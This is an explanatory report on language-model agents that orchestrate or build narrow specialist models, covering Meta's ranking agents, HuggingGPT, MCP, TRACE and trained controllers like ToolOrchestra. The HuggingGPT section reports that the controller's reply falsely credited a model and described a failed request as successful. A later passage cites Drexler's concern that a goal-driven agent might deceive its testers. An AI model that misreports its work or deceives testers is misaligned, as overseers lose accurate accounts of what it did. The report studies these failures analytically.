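# General language-model agents that orchestrate and build narrow specialist models

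## General models, narrow models and the question about AI services

Many of the machine learning models that companies use every day do a single job. One estimates whether a person will click on an ad, another flags suspicious payments, and another predicts whether a molecule will dissolve in water. A large language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT can do many jobs, including drafting a letter, fixing a program and summarizing a contract. In recent years engineers have begun to use language models to run and build the single-purpose ones. The language model may call a specialist model in the middle of a task, or it may write the code that trains the specialist, monitor the training run and repair what breaks.

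Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks ads with dozens of separate models, each with its own objective (clicks, conversions or views) and its own place in the apps. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve these models. An engineer names a ranking model, an objective and a compute budget. A language model then reads the ranking model's current configuration and the record of earlier attempts, and proposes changes with a reason for each. Once the engineer approves a plan, the language model edits a copy of the code, runs a short trial, submits the full training job and compares the result with the current version. The session ends with either a written proposal or a written record that nothing helped. On one experimental ranking model, which still only ranks ads, the best set of changes cut prediction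 error by about 2.6 percent.

The language model in this case is a general model, meaning a large model, usually a language model, that handles many kinds of task without retraining for each. Gao and colleagues could swap models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families in and out of the same system because none of them had been built for advertising. The ad ranker is a narrow model, or specialist, which means that its makers trained it for one task or domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI. The boundary is not always clear. The same report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several tasks, for instance finding where a drug molecule binds. When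 a language model uses it to predict a structure, though, AlphaFold 3 is a specialist, because it covers one domain well and is no help outside it.

Both kinds of model get their abilities from training. The model makes predictions on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large set of radiological images. In Meta's system, the language model changes the code and settings, and ordinary training software adjusts the ranker's weights.

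The system is an agent because the language model runs in a loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes a loop in which, at each step, the surrounding software gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model either makes its next tool call or ends the task. A tool call is a structured request to run other software, which may itself be a model, and return the result. The program that runs the loop is the harness, which some authors call scaffolding. It also gives the model its tools, memory, permissions and checks. Meta's harness includes a library of procedures for ads ranking, a sealed-off copy of the codebase and a command that suspends the loop for the hours a training job takes.

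Some definitions of an agent require more than a loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that plans, acts over several steps and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Meta's system fits this definition poorly because an engineer can approve, change or stop the work at the end of every stage. The loop is the better test here because it treats supervision separately, and the amount of supervision varies a good deal between systems.

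Narrow models are also easy to confuse with narrow agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents, such as the coding agent Claude Code, from domain-specific ones, such as a customer-service agent that can only look up and refund airline tickets. The airline agent may well run on a general model. It is narrow because its harness gives it only a few tools, and a developer could remove that limit in an afternoon. An ad ranker is narrow because of how it was trained, so changing its permissions would not enable it to summarize a contract.

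### Calling and building

A general model can call a narrow model, which means using its output while working on a request. Suppose a chemist asks an agent which of fifty compounds are likely to be toxic. The general model sends the compounds to a toxicity predictor, gets back fifty scores and writes its answer from them. When the general model also splits the request into subtasks and decides which model or tool handles each, it acts as a controller, or orchestrator. Both models run for every request, and the quality of the answer depends on whether the general model picked the right specialist, sent it a sensible input and interpreted its output correctly.

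In the Meta case, the general model builds the narrow one. It produces, tunes or repairs the narrow model, which then runs without it. When somebody opens Instagram and the ranker scores the candidate ads, no language model like the agent's takes part. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement at YouTube, where agents built on Google's Gemini models propose, train and test changes to the model that ranks videos.

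A general model that improves a service can run far less often than one that handles every request. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) ran agents for 31 days on a Meta model that ranks search suggestions. The campaign went through 131 rounds, each with one call to Claude Opus 4.8 for research, one for choosing candidate changes and, nominally, seven for writing the code, or about 1,200 calls in total. The ranking model is part of a system that receives over a billion requests a day, each of which would need its own call if a language model handled them instead. A general model can therefore shape a service even when cost and speed make it impractical to run on every request.

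A controller that misreads a specialist's score spoils one answer, while a flaw that an agent builds into a ranker affects every later prediction until somebody finds it. But engineers can test a new ranker for a week before it serves most users, whereas a controller makes its choices during the request, when there is little time for anyone to check them.

One system can both call narrow models and build them. An agent that builds models mostly calls training and evaluation software, but some of its tools may also be specialist models. Meta (2026), describing another of its agents, the Ranking Engineer Agent, mentions work on fine-tuning specialist models to suggest which experiments to run. The agent would then be using narrow models to build others.

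### Narrow does not mean small

Some specialist models are very large, though many are small. The clearest example is Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, which serves ads on Instagram. According to Meta, it has on the order of a trillion parameters and needs as much computation as a top language model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), roughly ten billion operations. It must respond in about a tenth of a second so that the ad is ready when the page loads. Meta launched it on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025 and credits it with a 3 percent increase in ad conversions among targeted users.

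A trillion parameters in a ranking model are not equivalent to a trillion in a language model, because many of the ranker's parameters are stored in lookup tables. Most of a ranker's inputs are identifiers for particular users, advertisers and pages, and the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for the identifiers it handles. The embedding tables take up about a terabyte, more than any single graphics processor can store, so Meta splits them across several. Each request needs only the rows for the identifiers involved, so a large part of the parameter count is looked up as needed and adds little computation. Comparing the two kinds of model by computation is fairer, and this is a large model by that measure too.

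Meta's new ad-ranking model is practical to run partly because it does the heavy work on the person once per request and shares the result among the candidate ads. Older rankers processed each pairing of a person and an ad separately, so they repeated the work on the person's history for every candidate. The shortcut depends on the task always having the same shape, one person and many ads, and a general model can't count on that.

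Narrowness therefore describes what a model is for, which is a separate question from its size. The forecast that general models will become cheap enough to replace small ones is different from the forecast that they will replace narrow ones, and evidence for the first does little to support the second.

### The long tail

Large companies run far more narrow models than their experts can look after. Meta (2025) reported that Instagram's recommendations alone used over 1,000 models. Besides ranking the visible feeds, these models choose which comments to show, which notifications count as important and whom a user might want to tag in a post. Each of these places has several stages, in which models that need little compute narrow a large pool of candidates and models that need more compute rank the few that remain. At each stage, engineers also run experimental versions alongside the established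 model. The number of models therefore overstates the number of different jobs, and some models exist only as long as an experiment lasts.

Still, it was more than the company could keep track of. Product teams kept separate lists of their production models, if they kept any, and drops in quality went unnoticed. Meta created a central registry that records what each model does and how much the business depends on it, so that engineers spend most of their effort on the most important ones. This policy is sensible, and it means that less important models get less attention by design.

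These make up the long tail: the many narrow models that each serve a small use or get little expert attention. Experts don't have time to improve them all. Gao and colleagues estimate that a single attempt to improve one ads model takes a senior engineer days to weeks, from the idea through coding, training and failed runs to the final proposal. If a team had thirty models and twenty promising techniques, there would be 600 pairings to try, and at one week each they would take one engineer more than eleven years. Teams try a small fraction of the possible pairings, mostly on the models that earn the most. A technique that has worked on one model may never be tried on a similar one, because each model has its own data, design and infrastructure limits, and adapting the technique takes work. Both accounts come from one very large advertising business, and a hospital or a factory with six models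 will have a different problem. But the arithmetic is similar wherever there are many models and few experts, and it explains why an agent that works cheaply and without fatigue can help most in the long tail.

### The question

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general capability could come from many bounded services, including services that develop new services, without any single all-purpose agent. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Seven years later, narrow models are still everywhere, which can be read as evidence for his view (the services reading). But general agents increasingly run and build these models, which supports an infrastructure reading, in which narrow models are equipment that a general agent uses, makes and replaces. We would expect many narrow models under either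 reading, so counting them will not show which is right. The open question is whether general capability is taking the form of many narrow models, or whether general agents already have it and use narrow models as components.

The answer affects how people can make such systems safe, because a bounded part can be tested alone, sometimes against definite thresholds. For example, Meta tracks two numbers for each action that an Instagram ranking model predicts, such as a like or a comment. Calibration is the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, so a perfect predictor scores 1. Normalized entropy is the model's average error (its log loss) divided by the error from predicting the overall average rate every time. Lower is better, and at 1 the model is no better than that constant guess. If either number leaves its healthy range for any predicted action, the model is considered unstable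 and Meta's monitoring can raise an alert. Drexler thought that tests of separate components would also be easier to interpret than tests of the same ability inside an agent, because an agent with goals of its own might have an incentive to deceive its testers.

He did not think testing the parts was enough, and accepted that some combinations of well-behaved components could produce unexpected harmful behavior. Tests of a part also cover only what somebody thought to measure. The search ranker from the 31-day campaign beat the old one on the scores its agents were optimizing, but it made the page appear more slowly, which those scores did not measure.

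With a general agent, the difficulty starts earlier, with choosing what to test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare language model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will do. In a questionnaire, the model gets a short description and picks from a few options, whereas an agent gets a stream of emails, files and chat messages that may never state the important fact outright, and its output turns into actions. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is open. If they are right, testers have to examine the model, the harness and the tools together, and each new tool, including a narrow model, is a reason to test again.

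When an agent builds narrow models, both the agent and the models need scrutiny. Engineers can test a finished model by itself, but a good result doesn't show how the agent behaved while building it, what else it edited or how much computing it used. Meta confines its Ranking Engineer Agent to the ads-ranking codebase, has engineers approve the agent's access and compute budget beforehand, and halts or pauses runs that reach the limit. These restrictions are all in the harness and don't make the underlying language model any less general.

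## How a language model plans, selects and calls specialist models

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) was an early system in which a language model decided which specialist models to call, in what order and with what inputs. It connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. Many of these are specialists, for instance in finding the objects in a photograph or turning text into speech, and their developers usually publish a description of each one. ChatGPT handled only text at the time, so it needed other models for images and sound. Shen and colleagues reasoned that it could manage the specialists by reading these descriptions, without further training.

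### The four stages of HuggingGPT

The first stage is task planning. A prompt instructs ChatGPT to turn the user's request into a list of tasks in a fixed, machine-readable format. Each entry has four fields:

- the type of task, from a list of 24 such as object detection or text-to-speech
- an identifying number
- the numbers of any earlier tasks whose output this one needs
- the inputs, which can be text, an image, audio or video

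A task often needs an input that an earlier task has yet to produce, so ChatGPT writes a placeholder that names the earlier task. The prompt also contains a few example requests with their plans. It includes the chat history so that a user can refer back to an earlier picture.

The next step is model selection. For each task, the software discards every model of the wrong type, ranks the rest by number of downloads, and keeps the top few, because the descriptions of all the suitable models would not fit in one prompt. This excludes even very good models if few people have downloaded them. ChatGPT then reads the remaining descriptions, picks one model and gives a reason.

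Ordinary software, rather than a language model, controls the third stage, task execution. It starts each task once the tasks it depends on have finished, and replaces the placeholders with the real files or text. Tasks that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. HuggingGPT runs some common models on its own machines, which is faster, and uses Hugging Face's servers for the others.

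In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and the raw results, and writes an answer. The raw results include labels with probabilities, bounding-box coordinates and file locations.

### One request from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, a user supplies a photo of a boy and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, then a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT divides this request into six tasks.

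| Task | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pose detection | The photo of the boy | An image of his pose |
| 2 | Image generation from a pose | The output of task 1 and the text "a reading girl" | The new picture |
| 3 | Image classification | The output of task 2 | Labels with probabilities |
| 4 | Object detection | The output of task 2 | Boxes around objects |
| 5 | Image captioning | The output of task 2 | "a girl sitting on a bed reading a book" |
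| 6 | Text-to-speech | The output of task 5 | An audio file |

Task 2 can't start until task 1 finishes. Tasks 3, 4 and 5 can run once the new picture exists, and task 6 can start once the caption is ready. The shortlist for object detection included a general detector, a very small detector and a model that finds tables in documents. Hugging Face lists all three under object detection, so ChatGPT had only their names and descriptions to work out that the table detector was unsuitable for a picture of a girl. It chose the general detector.

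The specialists exchange only files and text. The speech model receives one sentence and has no access to the picture, so if the captioning model had misidentified the book, the recording would have repeated the mistake. Tasks 3 and 4 contribute nothing to the recording. The written reply nevertheless includes the false claim that the classification model helped to produce the caption; the plan gave the captioning model only the picture. The error is harmless here, but it shows that the log of tasks and results is a more reliable record of what the system did than the reply.

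### Scores from 2023

Shen and colleagues evaluated planning separately because a bad plan undermines every later step. They gathered 3,497 requests, of which 1,450 needed a single task, 1,917 needed a sequence and 130 needed a plan with branches. Writing reference plans by hand would have taken too long, so they used GPT-4, and experts wrote plans for another 46 complex requests. GPT-4 also judged whether a plan was accurate, answering yes or no. It was instructed to ignore each task's inputs, so a plan that sent the wrong picture to the right kind of model could still pass. Comparing plans with GPT-4's reference plans also measures agreement with GPT-4, which can differ from correctness.

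In the more informative human evaluation, three experts rated each stage of the system's work on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, they judged the plan a sensible response to the request in 78.47 percent of cases, the choice of models sensible in 84.29 percent, and the final result satisfactory in 63.08 percent. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models that run agents in 2026, so these scores don't show how well a current controller would do. Its failures are more useful to study, because later systems have had to deal with the same kinds of failure.

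### Where the chain breaks

A plan can contain the wrong task. HuggingGPT's prompt includes an example plan that uses a pose-detection task to fulfill a request for an edge drawing of a photo. Pose detection locates a person's limbs, so that plan would produce nothing useful for a photo of a teapot.

A plan can also name the right task but give it the wrong input. In one printed conversation, the user asks for an edge drawing of a photo of giraffes and zebras, and then for a new picture of a zoo based on the drawing. ChatGPT picks the right kind of model for the second request but sends it the original photo instead of the drawing. The software raises no error because a photo is a valid image, so the model returns a picture and ChatGPT's reply describes the request as successful.

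Model descriptions cause a different problem, because developers write them partly to attract users. The description of FLAN-T5, a text model on HuggingGPT's list, opens by calling it "just better at everything" than its predecessor. Even an accurate description does not always help. The list's example of a model for classifying rows of a table detects leukemia cells, and it would pass the filter for a user with a table of loan applications. ChatGPT could work out from the description that the model is unsuitable, but the prompt tells it to select one model from the list and gives it no way to reject them all.

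Finally, a specialist can be wrong without anybody noticing. In the paper's example, three models examine a photo of a tiger. The captioning model describes a zebra, but the classification model identifies a tiger with 89 percent confidence. The classification result exposes the captioning mistake, and ChatGPT correctly tells the user the animal is a tiger. ChatGPT did less well on what the tiger was doing. The question-answering model's top answer was "sitting", at 83 percent, followed by "laying down" at 74 percent. ChatGPT reported that the animal was lying down, with 77.8 percent confidence. That may well be right, since the caption agreed, but none of the models had produced the 77.8 percent figure.

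Even a correct routing decision fails if the software can't read it. Zhou and Chan (2026), in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, tested controllers that fill in a short record for each request: where it should go, how confident the controller is, whether the request needs memory or a tool, and a brief reason. A wrong destination misroutes the request, and a malformed record can stop the system altogether. Across 15,552 requests to models from OpenAI, Google's Gemini family and Meta's Llama family, no output format was best for every family. Some formats that worked reliably with the OpenAI and Gemini models were much less accurate with Llama. A developer who replaces the controller therefore has to test its connections to the rest of the system again, even if the new model is better in general.

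### How errors compound

If each step in a chain succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nothing catches them, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95 percent per step, a five-step chain succeeds about 77 percent of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36 percent. Raising each step to 99 percent brings the twenty-step chain up to about 82 percent.

In HuggingGPT's human evaluation, raters judged its plans sensible 78.47 percent of the time and its choices of models sensible 84.29 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 66 percent, close to the measured success rate of 63 percent. The small gap suggests that the specialists and the final reply added few errors, but the calculation is rough because a request can sometimes succeed despite a flawed plan.

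Errors are often not independent. If some requests are hard, the same ones tend to fail at several steps. In the extreme case where all five steps fail on the same 5 percent of requests, the whole chain succeeds 95 percent of the time. Some steps also don't affect the result the user wants. In the request for a girl reading a book, only four of the six tasks lead to the recording.

Checks help more than either of these. Suppose a check catches half of all failures and the system then retries the step once, with the same chance of success. Each 95 percent step becomes about 97.4 percent reliable, and the chain of five rises from 77 to about 88 percent. If the check catches every failure, the chain reaches almost 99 percent. The value of a check therefore depends on which errors it can detect. The zoo picture got through because it looked like a good result.

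### Tool calling since 2023

HuggingGPT wrote its whole plan before running any specialist, so it couldn't change the plan when a result was poor. Other agents of the time chose one step at a time, which Shen and colleagues noted took many more calls to the language model and could leave the agent in an endless loop. They also noted that planning everything at once didn't guarantee that each step was right. Many later systems work in a loop anyway, and some split the work among several models.

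SAGE, a system from the Technical University of Berlin, divides the language model's work into choosing tools, constructing the calls, evaluating the results and writing the answer (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026). Evaluation is the important addition, because the model compares the results with the user's request and can make further calls. In the simplest version, one model does all four jobs in a loop, and another version uses an orchestrator. An older version gave separate models the jobs of selecting, formulating, calling and evaluating, but Strehlow and colleagues now consider it outdated because the newer methods perform better and are easier to maintain.

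The software around the model also checks each call before sending it. If a tool expects a number and the model has written it as text, SAGE tries to convert it. This prevents many failures, but it would not have helped with the zoo picture, because the wrong file name was still the type of input the tool expected.

The largest change since 2023 is a standard way to connect tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications to outside systems. Without tools, a model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). With MCP, a developer puts one or more tools behind a program called a server. The agent's harness requests a list of the server's tools, with each one's name, purpose and accepted inputs, and shows the list to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the harness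 sends it to the server and returns the result. The sample request in mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) calls a tool named "search_issues" with the query "crash". An agent could call a toxicity predictor through the same kind of server, in the same way it would call a calendar.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the protocol's software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the kits, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but MCP has clearly become the usual way to connect language models to outside tools.

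A July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless, which means that a server no longer has to remember each agent that connects to it. Every request now carries the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the harness can also keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server permits. Some tools still need to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished analysis. In the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), the server gives the agent an identifier for this, and the agent includes it as an ordinary input in the next call. This resembles HuggingGPT's placeholders and can fail in the same way, because a call with the wrong identifier is still well formed.

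A standard also makes it easy to connect too many tools. If each description takes 200 tokens, 500 tools use 100,000 tokens before the model reads the request, and a longer list contains more tools that resemble one another. The harness can keep a copy of the list to avoid fetching it again, but any description the model is to consider must still go into its prompt. The harness can instead search the list first and show the model only the few descriptions that seem relevant, as HuggingGPT did with its filter and download ranking. Drexler's services would also need to be matched well to tasks. MCP gives descriptions a common format but doesn't check whether they are true.

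### An agent that improves drug molecules

A more careful version of the same design can be useful in drug discovery. Chemists start with a lead, a compound that binds to a disease target, and have to turn it into a usable medicine. The body must absorb it, and it must reach the right tissue without being toxic. Chemists look for small changes that improve these properties, since a large change could stop the compound from binding.

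Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Lead Optimization via Agentic Tool Planning*, built an agent called TRACE. Its controller, GPT-4o mini, is a small general model from 2024 that can call four specialist language models to propose modified molecules. Chemistry researchers fine-tuned the specialists on a large set of molecule pairs in which the second molecule is a slightly altered, better version of the first. The specialists differ in the general model they started from, Llama or Mistral, and in whether their training covered four properties or six. Separate software scores the proposals. A standard chemistry program calculates two properties, and a trained predictor called ADMET-AI estimates three others: whether a compound enters the brain, whether the intestine absorbs it and whether it causes mutations.

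TRACE works on a molecule as follows:

1. The controller receives the lead, written as a line of text, and the property to improve. It returns a list of tool calls, each of which names one of the four specialists and one of six prepared prompts. It does not write any molecules itself.
2. The chosen specialist proposes a modified molecule.
3. The software checks that the proposal is a valid structure and is still similar enough to the lead, and then scores the property.
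4. If the proposal fails a check or brings no improvement, the software adds the failure to the prompt and runs the same specialist once more.
5. The best molecule becomes the starting point for the next step. After three steps, TRACE returns the best one it has seen, which may come from an earlier step.

The software measures similarity by breaking both molecules into small structural features and dividing the number of features they share by the number that occur in either. Identical sets of features score 1, and TRACE requires at least 0.5. It always compares a proposal with the original lead, because three small changes in a row could otherwise add up to a very different molecule.

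In one published example, the goal is to get a compound into the brain. The lead compound has a rigid system of rings with an acid group and two chlorine atoms attached. The first step removes the acid group, which makes the molecule less polar. Later steps try a related group in that position and then change the chlorine atoms. The rings stay unchanged throughout.

The important difference from HuggingGPT is that TRACE scores every proposal before using it (steps 3 and 4), so it catches invalid molecules and useless changes. This kind of check made a large difference in the arithmetic above. It works only as well as the scoring software, however, and a predictor that is wrong about a molecule will pass the error on.

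### How much the planning adds

Li and colleagues compared TRACE with its own specialists working alone, counting a success when the result was a valid molecule that scored better than the lead by any margin. Across the five properties, one of the stronger specialists succeeded 59 to 79 percent of the time, while TRACE succeeded 75 to 94 percent of the time when the controller chose one specialist per step. The specialists also had different strengths, which gives the controller a reason to choose between them. The six-property Llama model beat its Mistral counterpart by 81 percent to 74 on one property but lost by 48 percent to 59 on another.

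A second version of TRACE had higher success rates, between 89 and 97 percent. It records the sequences of specialists that worked on earlier molecules, and when a new molecule resembles one in the record, it follows the sequence that worked before. A third version runs the 24 combinations of four specialists and six prompts at every step and keeps the best result, which takes about 24 times as much computing. In the other versions, the controller guesses which combination is worth trying. A good plan is useful here mainly because it avoids most of the computing needed to try them all.

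These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from planning, because the lone specialist has one attempt, while TRACE has three steps, a second try at each step and a predictor to pick the winner. The extra steps clearly matter, since in the expensive version the best molecule came from the third step in 57 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the property. A fairer test of the controller would keep the steps, retries and scoring but choose the specialists at random. Li and colleagues do not report one. The scores are also weakened because the same predictors choose and grade the molecules, so the agent will tend to choose molecules that a predictor overrates. Nobody has made the molecules and tested them in a laboratory.

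A simple program is a useful comparison for a language-model agent, because the agent's score may depend heavily on information supplied with the task. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in which the language model proposes molecules itself instead of calling specialist models. The benchmark has 23 tasks, and the agent can have 50 molecules scored on each. The total score reflects how good the agent's best molecule was over the course of those 50 attempts, added up across tasks, with a maximum of about 22.5. An agent running on GPT-4o mini scored 14.44. When Qin and colleagues hid the task names and the list of known reference compounds, its score fell to 4.85, below the 7.06 of an older method with no language model. A simple program that submitted the reference compounds and then made tiny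 changes to the best one scored 12.16, 84 percent of the full agent's score. In one task, the list included haloperidol, an existing drug that already scored about 0.99 out of 1, which left almost no room for improvement.

A stronger model may do better without these hints. *SEISMO* (Krüger, Hunklinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the whole history of earlier attempts to make each new proposal. Running on Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 18.12 on the same benchmark with full task descriptions and 8.50 without them, which is still above the older method's score. TRACE's controller and the agent that Qin and colleagues tested both ran on GPT-4o mini, so neither result shows what a current general model could do as a controller or without specialists.

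Qin and colleagues ran a second test, in which a program estimated how tightly each molecule would bind to a protein. The combined score covered binding, general suitability as a drug and similarity to the starting molecule. A program that made random single changes beat the language model on binding and on the combined score, but not on suitability as a drug. The equivalent for TRACE would pick one of the four specialists at random at each step, and would need no more computation than the controller's own choices.

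## Training a controller to decide when to delegate

HuggingGPT and TRACE both used an off-the-shelf language model as the controller and guided its choices with a prompt. A developer can also train the controller with reinforcement learning. The controller attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to delegation. It trained Orchestrator-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to search, when to run code and when to call another language model, often a far larger one.

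Poor results from prompting in a pilot study motivated the move to training. The study tested GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B as prompted controllers on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of PhD-level questions in many subjects. Each controller could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two mid-sized Qwen models, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73 percent of cases, and GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent.

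Instead of training a controller, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed formula in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*. The formula scores each possible action by its expected gain, minus penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition, and the operator sets the weights by hand. They chose it partly because a trained controller needs more data, and retraining when tool prices change. On 200 questions, the formula did worse than a plain loop in which the model chose its own next step. Its answers scored 0.236 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.266 for the loop, and it used more than twice as many tokens.

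### What the controller sees and does

Orchestrator-8B works from a list that presents every tool in the same format, whether it is a search engine, a flight-status lookup or GPT-5. To describe each language model on the list, Su and colleagues ran it on ten sample tasks and had another language model write a description from the transcripts and results, instead of using the developer's own. The description of Qwen3-32B, for instance, lists strengths in mathematics and biology and a weakness in exact chemical names. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this method leaves less room for promotional claims than the descriptions HuggingGPT used.

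The controller runs in an ordinary agent loop of up to 50 turns. On each turn it sees the user's request, any preference the user has stated, and the record so far, then writes out some reasoning before its next tool call. Unlike HuggingGPT, it can try a different model after a poor result.

### The reward

During training, the controller makes eight attempts at each task. For each attempt, the software records whether the answer was correct, what the attempt cost in dollars, how long it took and how often it called each tool. GPT-5 judges correctness by comparing the answer with a reference. The software then rescales every quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the eight attempts, so that the cheapest attempt scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0. If *m* stands for these rescaled scores and *p* for the weight the user puts on each, the reward is:

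R = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost 0.5 and time 0.5, and has no preference among tools. The eight attempts cost between 4 and 24 cents and take between 5 and 15 minutes, and some of them fail. A correct attempt that costs 9 cents and takes 10 minutes scores 0.75 for cost and 0.5 for time, so its reward is 1 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1.625. The reward is still 1 for a correct attempt that is the slowest and most expensive, and 0 for any wrong attempt.

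The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each change. The controller learns accuracy from tasks that it solves in only some of its eight attempts. If all eight succeed, their rewards differ only because of cost, time and tool preferences, so the controller learns to be more economical. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the software discards the group.

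The weights also let a user favor certain tools. In one example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so local search and two models that the company can host get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. The formula is flawed here because credit rises with the number of calls to a preferred tool. A correct attempt that searches the files six times gets more credit than one that searches them once, and with a cost weight of 0, nothing penalizes the extra calls.

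Su and colleagues trained the controller on an existing set of reasoning questions and on about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, including medicine, railways and restaurants. For each domain, a language model wrote a small database, functions to query and change it, and then tasks with known solutions. An attempt succeeded only if it left the database in the right state and gave the user the required information. The available tools and their prices varied from task to task, so the controller could not just memorize which tool was best.

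### Scores and costs

Su and colleagues tested the controller on HLE, FRAMES and τ²-Bench. Each FRAMES question requires facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecom, retail and airline companies. Every system in the table below had search, code execution and the customer-service functions, and some could also call other language models. The scores are percentages, and cost and time are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

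| Controller | Could call other models | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
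| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | No | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Yes | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |

Orchestrator-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, so comparing the two with the same tools isolates the effect of training. Training added between 6 and 8 points on each benchmark and cut the cost by two-thirds. Access to stronger models improved scores more than training did, raising Qwen3-8B from 4.7 to 30.6 percent on HLE without this training. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, which Su and colleagues attribute to its tendency to delegate to GPT-5-mini.

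Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 working without other models by only 2 to 2.5 points. The lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful, because OpenAI had reported 84.2 percent for GPT-5, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7. The cost saving is more convincing, since Orchestrator-8B cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 on all three benchmarks.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but training still helps newer ones. *AgentOrch* (2026) tested controllers that write a whole workflow before any tool runs, much as HuggingGPT did. Fine-tuning on examples of complete workflows improved all five models, and adding reinforcement learning improved only some of them further. With the better of the two training methods for each model, workflow accuracy rose by an average of 12 points.

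### Parallel subtasks and progress so far

Orchestrator-8B makes its calls one at a time. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter controller that can run independent subtasks in parallel, as HuggingGPT does. In each round, the controller sets a milestone, an intermediate result that can be checked, and plans only the subtasks for that milestone. After running them, it sets another milestone or answers.

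One test question is about a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Three men consecrated its subject as a bishop, and the task is to name the one who never became pope. The controller's first milestone is to identify the subject, and its second is to find the three names. For the third, two agents check two of the names in parallel, and then a stronger agent checks the last one. The controller gives the simple lookups to the cheaper agent throughout.

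In a long task it is hard to tell which decision caused a failure. Liu and colleagues therefore go back to a decision, make a different one from the same starting point, and run the rest of the task again. They reward each decision separately for success, for costing less than its alternatives and for producing a plan that the software can run. To account for the number of reruns, the success reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed every time in the same number of runs. This reward is 0.83 for one success in one run, 0.996 for four in four, and 0.5 for no successes. A failed decision can still get some credit for low cost, which ToolOrchestra rules out, but cost has only a tenth of the weight of success.

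The system, E3-Orch, beat the strongest competitor on all seven benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as many points per token, with tokens from expensive agents counting for more, and ran 17 to 40 percent of its calls in parallel. When Liu and colleagues had the controller plan the whole task at once instead of milestone by milestone, scores fell by 4 to 6 points and token use rose by 27 to 85 percent.

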